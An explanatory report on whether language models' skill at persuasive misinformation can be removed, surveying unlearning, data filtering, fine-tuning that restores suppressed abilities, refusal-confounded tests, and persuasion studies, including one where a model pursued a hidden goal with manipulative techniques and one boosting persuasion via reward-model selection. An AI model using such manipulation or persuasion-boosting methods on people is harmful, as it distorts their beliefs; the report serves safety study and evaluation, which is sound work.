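# Is a language model's ability to write persuasive misinformation a general skill or a removable body of knowledge?

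## What does it mean for this ability to be general or separable?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. The same model can draft a letter, explain a tax form, argue one side of a debate or, if asked, write false claims that readers find convincing. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the writer's intent. Disinformation is misinformation produced to deceive.

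Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability from a model or prevent the model from acquiring it. Whether this could work for persuasive misinformation depends on what the ability consists of. It may be a body of knowledge, like a set of laboratory protocols, which developers could in principle delete without affecting the rest of the model. Or it may be a by-product of writing and arguing well, so that deleting it would damage those abilities too. An ability is separable if people can raise or lower it without a matching change in related useful abilities, and general if they cannot. Separability is a matter of degree, and an ability can have some separable parts.

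The view that writing persuasive misinformation is a general ability appears in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from the University of California, Berkeley. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) wrote there that misinformation risks arise from "meta-capabilities or foundational capabilities". They contrasted these with the other dual-use abilities they covered (abilities that serve both good and harmful ends), such as help with chemical and biological weapons. They added that finding a foundational ability in a test may not call for the same response, which is to stall a model's development or release. They made the claim about meta-capabilities in one sentence, without defining the term or giving an argument. The term probably means an ability that many other abilities draw on.

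The sentence about foundational capabilities also comes from a case study on misinformation, defined there as false information that people share without meaning to deceive anyone. Raman and colleagues list three sources of it inside the model: hallucination (fluent statements with no basis in fact), sycophancy (bending an answer towards the user's opinion) and failure to correct a mistake in the user's question. These are mostly faults, and elsewhere they group misinformation with the harms that come from "model limitations". Someone who requests a persuasive falsehood needs close to the opposite, a model that can control the false claim it makes and present it well. One of their proposed remedies, a confidence score for each answer, could help a reader spot a hallucination but would do little about a falsehood written on request. They do name targeted disinformation as a concern elsewhere,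 under persuasion and manipulation, but the sentence about foundational capabilities covers only misinformation. Their claim is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing for persuasive falsehoods written on request.

An earlier taxonomy, in Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues' *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), put misinformation in one risk area and disinformation campaigns in another, under malicious uses. It traced misinformation partly to the way models learn, since the statistical methods are poor at telling correct statements from incorrect ones. Weidinger and colleagues also suggested that the origin of a harm can point to its remedy, though they warned that it is an imperfect guide. For example, a model leaks private data because the data was in its training set, so developers can curate the training set. The origin of a model's ability to write persuasive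 falsehoods matters for the same reason, because curation could target the ability if it came from an identifiable set of texts, but not if it came from more or less everything the model read.

### How a model gains abilities, and how developers try to remove them

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts and ways of arguing all at once. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this stage often needs the most computation and data.

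Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model behaves. In this stage, the model learns to follow instructions and to decline some of them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it in post-training, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, can use it too. Some methods make fine-tuning less expensive by changing only a small set of parameters.

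Data filtering happens before any of this. Developers remove chosen text from the training data so that the model never learns from it. It is hard to remove enough of the unwanted text without also losing text that useful abilities depend on.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or behaviour. A common method trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly while keeping its predictions good on other text.

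A model that no longer shows an ability may still have it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites work arguing that safety fine-tuning often acts as a wrapper, suppressing what the model learned in pretraining but leaving most of it in place.

### Knowledge, skill and propensity

When people ask whether a model "can" write misinformation, they mix up knowledge, skill and propensity. Knowledge is a particular fact or procedure that the model has stored, such as the date of a battle or the wording of an old rumour. A skill, such as putting points in order or adapting an explanation to a child, applies to any subject. A propensity is what the model tends to do when prompted, which may be much less than it can do.

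Knowledge and skill are harder to separate than those definitions suggest. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger points out that skills also depend on information. Writing a Python program requires knowing Python's syntax, which he thinks developers could in principle remove in much the same way as a fact. He includes "known persuasion strategies" in a list of information that might be worth removing from some models. If he is right, persuasion might be removable even if it is a skill. Whether it can be removed separately depends on how much of the underlying information other tasks also need. Persuasive writing draws on some knowledge that is useful for almost any writing, such as how to open a paragraph, whereas Python syntax has little use outside programming.

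Propensity is easier to distinguish from ability in principle, though experiments often fail to separate them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate tests for whether a model has a harmful capability and whether it tends to use it. Researchers can test whether a model will write misinformation by sending it ordinary requests and counting how often it does, but they need its best attempt to find out whether it can. One good attempt is enough to show the ability, but a model that refuses a thousand times may still have it.

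A score that mixes the two can mislead badly, as *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) shows. The paper runs nine published persuasion tests on fifteen models. In the test it calls False Claim, a model receives a factual question and a wrong answer, then writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer, using one of eleven set strategies. A second model reads the paragraph and answers the question. The score is how often the second model gives the wrong answer.

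Models with greater general capability tended to get lower False Claim scores. The rank correlation was −0.57, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match and −1 means they are reversed. The more capable models were declining the task, often without saying so, which means their lower scores don't show that they are less able to write convincing falsehoods. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim it was supposed to support in 64% of its paragraphs. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs declined, openly or by correction, ranged from 12% to 84%.

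When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that did argue for the falsehood, the ranking changed to follow capability. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of those paragraphs, compared with a median of 63%. This evidence is limited because the reader was a language model, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person. The paragraphs that a model does write when it often refuses may also be the easier ones, which would inflate its success rate. Still, a low score on the original measure did not show that a model lacked the ability. Developers can measure the ability more accurately by testing a model before its final safety training.

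A model's propensity to manipulate can also change without a matching change in its effect on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In others, it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive. In the public policy discussions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the techniques when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Both versions influenced participants more than written information cards did, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions' influence on policy views. A count of manipulative phrases is therefore a poor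 measure of persuasive effect, the change in belief that a message causes, and a method that made such phrases rarer might leave that effect unchanged.

### A leaflet about water meters

Suppose someone asks a model for a one-page leaflet making the false but low-stakes claim that a town's new water meters cause headaches. The leaflet needs roughly the following.

| What the leaflet needs | Where it comes from | Stored fact or skill? |
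|---|---|---|
| The claim that the meters cause headaches | The user types it into the request | Neither: it comes from outside the model |
| Plausible detail, such as where a meter sits in a house or how people describe a headache | Ordinary writing about homes and health | Stored facts, nearly all of them true and harmless |
| A choice of details that seem to support the claim | Practice with arguments of every kind | Skill |
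| Structure, from the opening line to the request at the end | Practice with leaflets, letters and articles | Skill |
| A neighbourly tone | Practice with many registers of writing | Skill |
| A sense of what the reader already believes and fears | Writing by and about people | Mostly skill, with some stored facts about the place |

The only false item in the table is the one the model does not have to store. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two abilities. A model can draw on prior knowledge, as when it names the official language of Austria, and it can adapt to something new in the prompt, such as an instruction to pretend that the language is Tagalog. The leaflet writer relies on the second ability for the false premise. Roger makes the related point that removing information from a model does not stop it from using the same information when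 a user puts it in the prompt.

A developer could try to remove all the model's stored facts about water meters. That would make the model worse at writing this leaflet, but also at writing the water company's own leaflet on how to read the meter. Users could still ask for misinformation about other subjects, such as streetlights.

The example leans towards the general view because the user supplies the lie. If the user instead asked for a rumour that would worry the town, the model could adapt rumours it had read, which are stored knowledge. It might also have learned narrative frames, which are recurring explanations that assign causes and blame, such as officials knowing of a danger and hiding it. It may be possible to remove some of this material, but it is unclear how much ability the model would lose, since a capable writer can also invent a rumour from scratch.

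Deception may require an ability that honest persuasion does not. Shevlane and colleagues, in their list of dangerous capabilities, break deception down into making believable false statements, predicting how a lie will affect a person and keeping track of what to withhold. A doctor explaining a treatment also has to predict how her words will affect the patient. Keeping track of what to withhold looks more specific to deception, and it would matter more in a long conversation than on a single page. But crime novelists do this too, so a model that lost the ability would be worse at fiction.

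By contrast, a question about the melting point of gallium has one precise answer, just under 30 °C. A model that was not trained on the figure might write well about gallium and still get the number wrong. The user can't supply the number, because that is what they are asking for. Only one number is correct, whereas many different leaflets would serve someone spreading a rumour. It is therefore clear what to remove. If developers could find and remove every passage that gives or implies the figure, the model would lose it and keep nearly everything else, though it might later look the figure up or work it out from other facts.

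### Five tests of separability

The leaflet makes the general view plausible, but an example like this cannot establish what happens inside a real model. Five kinds of experiment provide evidence about that.

One way to test whether the ability is general or separable is to check whether it rises with general ability across many models. Researchers score each model on standard benchmarks of knowledge and instruction following, then on persuasive writing, and compare the two rankings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plots such results and shows more capable models posing a higher risk of persuasion and manipulation. If the ability were separable, it could vary independently, with some weak models very good at it and some strong ones poor.

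Researchers can also train a model specifically to persuade, then check whether its mathematics, coding and general knowledge stay the same. If only its persuasiveness improves, at least some part of that ability is distinct from general ability.

The reverse experiment, in which researchers try to lower the ability alone by filtering or unlearning, matters more to a developer who wants a safer model. A model that writes worse misinformation but still scores well on school science may also have become worse at honest persuasion, fiction or plain explanation. Researchers need to test these abilities because they are the most likely to share components with writing misinformation. They also have to rule out that the model has merely become less willing to write it.

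Tamper resistance is measured by how much retraining it takes to bring the ability back. Roger describes an experiment he ran with Aghyad Deeb, in which they took a set of unrelated facts that an unlearning method should have removed, retrained the model on some of them, and checked whether the others returned. Learning one random birthday should not help anyone guess another, so if the held-out facts come back, they were in the model all along. They tried this on several datasets, including dates of historical events and invented birthdays. After retraining, no method came close to halving the model's accuracy on the held-out facts. Filtering can do better, at least in biology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained with safety in mind, that resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats.

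This test is harder to apply to a skill, because persuasive essays, unlike birthdays, are not independent of each other. If a model practises on fifty essays and then writes a good fifty-first, it may have recovered an old skill or learned it afresh, and the result looks the same. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from one dataset because practice on some of them could help with the rest. The distinction may matter less for safety than for theory, since an attacker who can restore the ability in an afternoon can use it in either case.

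The last test is whether a part of the network, or a pattern of activity in it, is specific to this ability. Researchers would have to find activity that accompanies persuasive writing, then switch it off and show that the model gets worse at writing persuasive falsehoods but not at other writing.

### Why the tests can disagree

These experiments measure different properties, and a result on one is surprisingly weak evidence about the others.

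Two abilities can grow together across models because increases in size and data improve both, even if neither depends on the other. For example, larger models tend to remember more of everything, so their factual knowledge of chemistry probably rises with general ability and looks inseparable from it in a comparison across models. Filtering the training data might still remove much of that knowledge. A comparison can just as easily make an ability look more separable than it is. On the raw False Claim scores, misleading writing seemed largely unrelated to general ability, or even negatively related to it, because of refusals.

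Improving an ability on its own does not show that it could be reduced on its own. A carpenter can learn to make picture frames in a week, but it would be much harder to take that ability away without also damaging how he measures and cuts. Training a model to persuade may similarly add a shallow habit or draw out skills the model already had. Removing the habit returns the model to its earlier level of persuasiveness, which may already be high.

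A drop in the ability may not survive retraining. Refusal training can stop a model from producing misinformation while its other scores hold steady, and a successful removal would produce the same results. A little fine-tuning may then undo the refusal training. Roger concluded that the unlearning methods he tested resemble refusal training more than the removal of information. Filtering adds another complication because it can change what a model tends to do as well as what it knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports evidence of both effects, whereas one hypothesis holds that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities.

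Whether an ability has an identifiable location inside a model is the weakest guide to whether it is separable. Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning certain information, which then has no location in the model. A model could also have a clear internal switch for writing persuasively that activates the same machinery it uses for honest essays. Turning off the switch would change the model's default behavior but leave the machinery intact for anyone who found another way to activate it.

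## Does misinformation writing improve as models get better at writing?

Language models could write believable false news by 2019. OpenAI released GPT-2 that February, after training it to predict text, and nobody had trained it to deceive. Kreps and colleagues had three sizes of GPT-2 write news articles from one sentence of a *New York Times* story. Readers gave the best articles from the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, a mean credibility score of 6.93, compared with 6.65 for a version about a quarter of its size. Grover, also from 2019, could write a whole article from a headline, and people found its articles more trustworthy than disinformation by human writers. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes both experiments in a review of earlier work,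 and also cites a contrary result in which readers judged AI-written fake news to be less accurate than fake news by people.

Readers can find an article credible without changing their minds. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, measured whether people came to agree with propaganda's false or slanted claims. They took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had exposed and that were probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. For each article, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the main claim, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as style examples. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. GPT-3 wrote three new articles for each claim, 18 in all.

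In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the six topics and gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended claim. Without those two, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the remaining gap with the real propaganda was not statistically significant. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the effect as 21.2 percentage points, which matches this smaller set. The effect for all 18 articles was 19.1 points.) Agreement reached 46.4% when Goldstein and colleagues stated the claim plainly in the prompt and corrected the English in the sample articles. GPT-3's main weakness was therefore that it sometimes failed to make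 the intended claim, which a person could fix in a few minutes.

As with the leaflet about water meters, the user supplied the claim, so GPT-3 did not need to have stored it. Here the user also supplied examples of the style.

Newer models were better at passing as human. Williams and colleagues had 13 models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024), write news articles, fake social media profiles, posts and replies for a made-up disinformation campaign in Britain. One claim was that a member of parliament had misused campaign funds. The 2,340 participants then guessed whether a person or an AI had written each item. The correlation between a model's age and how often participants took its items for human work was −0.82. They took 62% of Llama 3's items for human work, a higher share than for the items people had written.

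In that experiment, a model's size mattered less than its age. Microsoft's Phi-2, with about 2 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-4. The models did worst on a false story about a change to the date of local elections, which may mean that local knowledge helps a model write such stories. But the judges for those items all lived in London and may have been harder to fool.

### Persuasion and model size

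If writing persuasive misinformation is a general ability, more capable models should be better at it. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested a closely related prediction by measuring how well 24 models of different sizes could argue for political positions. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the leading commercial models of the time. The other 22 were open-weight models from five families, each a set of models released by one developer in several sizes. The smallest had 70 million parameters.

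Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned each open-weight model on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, with refusals removed, so that it would attempt the task but have no special training in persuasion. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on American policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read either one message written by a model or a person, or nothing. They all rated their support for the position on a scale from 0 to 100.

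A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank quickly. Each tenfold increase in parameter count added about 2.9 points (1.26 points per unit of the count's natural logarithm). Going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters therefore adds the same amount as going from 70 million to 700 million, although it takes a thousand times as many extra parameters.

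In direct comparisons, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. None of the 24 models significantly outperformed the human-written messages either.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 12 points for such messages. A logarithmic curve rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling, so the case for one depends on their second analysis, in which they looked at why the larger models did better.

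They first scored every message on three yes-or-no questions: whether it was in mostly correct English, whether it was on the assigned topic, and whether it argued for the assigned side. The total, from 0 to 3, was the message's task completion score. Two researchers scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 agreed with them 96% of the time and then scored the full set.

Next, they tested whether message length, vocabulary variety, readability, moral and emotional language, or task completion predicted how persuasive a model was. Only task completion was a reliable predictor. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less did not persuade people at all, while among models scoring between 2.5 and 3, persuasiveness was strongly linked to the score.

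Larger models also completed the task more reliably. The final analysis therefore put size and task completion into the same statistical model, which estimates what each one predicts when the other is held fixed. The link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, but task completion still predicted persuasion. This pattern, called mediation, suggests that size makes models more persuasive by making them better at completing the task. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect task completion scores, so they could not become more persuasive in this way.

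Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this explanation is tentative. They had not planned the analysis in advance and could not randomly assign size or task completion, so some other difference between the models may explain both. The score is also crude. It can identify messages that fail completely, but a dull message and a brilliant one can both get a 3, so it can't show whether better arguments matter once a message is coherent.

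Even so, the result suggests that persuasiveness depends mostly on basic competence, which models reach early. Any useful writing assistant has to write correct English, stay on topic and argue for the side the user asks for. To push a model back below that level, a developer would have to make it bad at one of these. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that persuasion is so close to creative writing and argumentation that training a model to be less persuasive could easily make it worse more broadly, though they did not test this.

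Other comparisons between models mostly show the same pattern. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments with human readers, reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 argued more persuasively than the 7- and 13-billion versions. In another experiment it covers, the smallest model was the worst at making a text more or less persuasive when told to, which fits the idea that larger models gain mainly by following instructions better. The clearest exceptions are small models with extra training for persuasion or for attracting attention online.

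The flattening doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the general view. Claude 3 Opus was far more capable than Qwen1.5-7B at most tasks, yet it was barely more persuasive. Persuasive writing seems to depend on general writing ability up to a point, after which gains in other abilities add little. The limit may come from the readers, since 200 words can only change a person's mind so much, and the human writers did no better. The topic also made a large difference. Messages about veterans' healthcare, for example, changed people's views much more than messages about affirmative action.

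Parameter count and release date are only rough measures of ability, as Phi-2 shows. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that success on their False Claim test correlated with general capability, refusals aside, but their readers were language models. The experiments with human readers described here do not provide such a correlation.

### Conversations with expert persuaders

A persuader can do more in a conversation than in a single message, such as answer objections. In 2024, even conversational models seemed roughly level with professional writers. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professionals. The AI was more persuasive in three of twelve cases, but not overall.

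By 2026, the best models were clearly more persuasive than people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a position on British policy, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The persuader was either a person or one of six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

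| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament for laypeople | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
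| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and the best could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate analysis, in which its lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching seemed to narrow the gap, although the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

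In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%.

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

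The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

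Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of the claims were false. However, the AI's task was to argue for a policy or a donation, not to defend a falsehood.

These experiments suggest that a persuasive model needs many relevant facts as well as basic writing competence. Removing those facts, like removing the facts about water meters, would make the model less useful, because it also needs them to answer ordinary questions about public policy. The ability to choose and explain such facts quickly is just as useful for helping a student revise for an exam.

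The evidence on claims is mainly correlational, because slowing the AI down changed the length and timing of its messages as well as the number of claims. The 2026 experiments did not compare small models with large ones, so they cannot show whether the levelling-off found in 2024 applies to conversations. The AI's effect was close to the 12-point ceiling for written messages, but the two figures come from different formats and control groups.

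### A propaganda site that adopted a language model

Experiments like these pay people to read or chat, which a propagandist usually can't do. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined a real influence operation before and after it started using a language model. The website DC Weekly belonged to a Russian propaganda network and posed as an American news outlet. It helped spread invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. It also published a constant stream of other news, probably to make the site look genuine.

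Until September 2023, the operators copied that news almost word for word from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit, an American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. From 20 September, they used a language model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The model sometimes left notes in the published text. One note identified the model as GPT-3, and others revealed parts of its instructions, including one to be cynical about the US government and NATO.

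The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and its articles covered a wider range of topics. To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

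People had written most of the older articles for partisan outlets, so the model roughly matched human propaganda, as GPT-3 had in the earlier experiment. The operators mainly needed it to rewrite a story with a different slant, which is much like making a press release sound less formal. This is good evidence that a general writing skill is useful to a real propaganda operation, but little evidence of whether a model could have invented the story about the yachts. The operators may also have changed other things at the same time, which could explain part of the increase in output.

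The larger benefit to propagandists may be the lower cost. Williams and colleagues estimated that ten articles a day from a commercial writing service would cost about $4,500 a month. The same number from Google's Gemini would have cost about 30 cents.

### Better writing or more propaganda?

Larger models may be more persuasive because they write better, but it may also be because they were trained on more propaganda. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) lists persuasive language in the training data as one possible source of models' persuasiveness. A model trained on enough persuasive text could learn to imitate it, and larger models are often trained on more text. If this were the main explanation, developers might be able to make models less persuasive by filtering that text out.

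The 2024 study of model size is some evidence against this. Models in the same family had mostly trained on the same or similar text, and size still predicted persuasion after Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for differences between families. The amount of text a model had trained on was a much weaker predictor than its size. The improvements that seemed to matter were also very basic skills, such as writing correct English and staying on topic, which a model can learn from cookery books and football reports.

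This doesn't rule out the propaganda explanation, because a larger model can learn more from the same text, including any propaganda in it. The total amount of text also doesn't show how much of it was persuasive. Even the small models were probably trained on a lot of political argument, so the study can't show how persuasive a model would be if it were trained on none.

None of these studies separates the two explanations. To do that, researchers could train several models of the same size on the same amount of text, changing only the share of propaganda and other persuasive writing, and then test how well the models' messages persuade people. If the models trained on almost no persuasive writing were just as persuasive, that would be strong evidence that the ability comes from general writing skill. If they were much worse, researchers would still need to check whether the models could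 pick up the style from a few examples in the prompt, like those Goldstein and colleagues gave GPT-3. If they could, a propagandist could easily undo the effect of filtering the training data by supplying such examples.

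## Can a model be made more persuasive without being made more capable?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found several ways to make a model more persuasive that are quicker than improving its general ability. Their study is the strongest evidence that persuasiveness doesn't come only from general ability, because it compares the effect of a model's size with the effects of extra training, different instructions and personal information about the reader.

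Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part in three experiments covering 19 models and 707 political issues. As in the 2026 experiments with expert debaters, participants rated a political position before and after talking to a persuader, but here the persuader was always a model. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

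The researchers also had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. To check its ratings, two professional fact-checkers rated the claims in 198 messages, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's.

The figures here come from the July 2025 preprint. The study later appeared in *Science*, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run it, published a summary the same day. *How do AI models persuade?* gives the same main results for model size, prompting and personalisation.

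### Model size and later training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's scale by its pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to pretrain it. For the open-weight models, this number is six times the parameter count multiplied by the number of words and word fragments in the training text. The largest model, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest, a version of Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters.

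Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points of persuasion. The gain was 1.83 points among the open-weight models that the researchers had given the same conversational training. A curve that levels off did not predict the results significantly better than a steady rise, so conversations showed no clear sign of the ceiling that the 2024 study estimated for written messages.

Size predicted persuasiveness much less well among commercial models, which each developer had trained in its own undisclosed way. Their gain per tenfold increase in size was 0.32 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the most persuasive model was not the largest.

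| Model | Estimated pretraining compute, with GPT-4o as 1 | Change in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.05 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o probably differ only in their post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. Size alone adds 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a developer would need roughly 160 times as much compute (10^(3.50/1.59)) to get the same gain that way.

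The figure of 160 times is only illustrative. Uncertainty in the slope alone puts the answer anywhere from 44 to 1,900 times. Comparing each version with the control group narrows the gap between them slightly, to 3.14 points, which lowers the figure to about 94 times. A model with 160 times GPT-4o's compute would be about 13 times the size of Grok-3, well outside the range the study covered. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so its place on the scale is an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-4o is also a commercial model, and the study found no reliable slope for commercial models. Using their 0.32-point slope would give an absurd answer of about 87 billion times.

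Even so, the comparison shows that post-training can matter more than a large increase in size, but it does not show that persuasion improved alone. OpenAI's newer training may also have made GPT-4o better at following instructions, explaining and much else, and the study compared the two versions on persuasion and accuracy, not on mathematics or coding. Testing whether persuasion can be separated from other abilities requires a case where those abilities stay fixed.

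### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to such a case with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. They began with 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, and each person's opinion before and after. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from any point in a conversation, how much the person's belief would change.

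At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

A rough calculation shows how much selection can achieve without teaching the persuading model anything. If the persuasiveness of its possible replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 random replies will be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than the average one, and the best of 20 about 1.9. A real reward model will often pick the wrong reply, so it captures only part of this gain. If its scores correlated at 0.3 with the replies' true persuasiveness, choosing from 12 would gain about half a standard deviation. Selection would gain nothing if all the replies were equally persuasive.

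The researchers tried the method on two open-weight Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. It added 2.32 points on average. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The smaller model had the same parameters with and without the reward model, so its own mathematics, coding and general knowledge must have been the same too. Adding the reward model had improved persuasion without changing the model's other abilities.

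However, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, a much more capable model, chose the small model's replies. Kobi Hackenburg, the study's joint lead author, said in a University of Oxford press release that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". In this experiment, the small model matched GPT-4o with that help. A propagandist with only a laptop would need a much smaller model to choose the replies, and it is unclear how well that would work.

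Fine-tuning the persuading model itself did much less. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Persuasion rose by 0.26 points, which may have been due to chance.

If persuasion were a set of techniques that a model could copy from good examples, this training should have worked better. But the examples may not have been very good. How much someone's opinion changes in one conversation depends heavily on the person, so some of the "most persuasive" conversations probably just had an open-minded participant. The reward model learned from about six times as many conversations, including unsuccessful ones, which may have helped it distinguish good replies from those that worked only because the participant was open-minded.

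Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. The models' developers may also have already trained them to write the kind of reply that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only compared replies to the same instructions, so selecting from a more varied set might produce larger gains.

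### Instructions, personal details and factual claims

Changing a model's instructions requires no training. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others described strategies from research on persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or deep canvassing (drawing out someone's views at length before making an argument).

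The most effective prompt was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave the AI the facts-and-evidence strategy in their 2026 experiments against expert debaters, so the AI's lead there may be due to the prompt as well as the models.

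A short instruction like this can't give a model a new ability, so the models must already have been able to argue from evidence. The prompt made them do so more often. Results from the basic prompt therefore reflect what the models tended to do when asked to persuade, and understate what they could do.

Giving the model personal information about participants made it only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried adding the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning on conversations that included details such as age and party, and giving those details to the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one. Noels and colleagues cite mixed results from other experiments. In one, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it knew a little about its opponent, but in another, targeted political messages were not necessarily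 better than good generic ones.

Adapting to a reader may still be important. The experiment measured only the value of the extra details, and even without them, the models could read what participants wrote and answer their objections.

The number of factual claims did predict persuasion, as in the 2026 experiments. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across all the combinations of model, training and prompt tested, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

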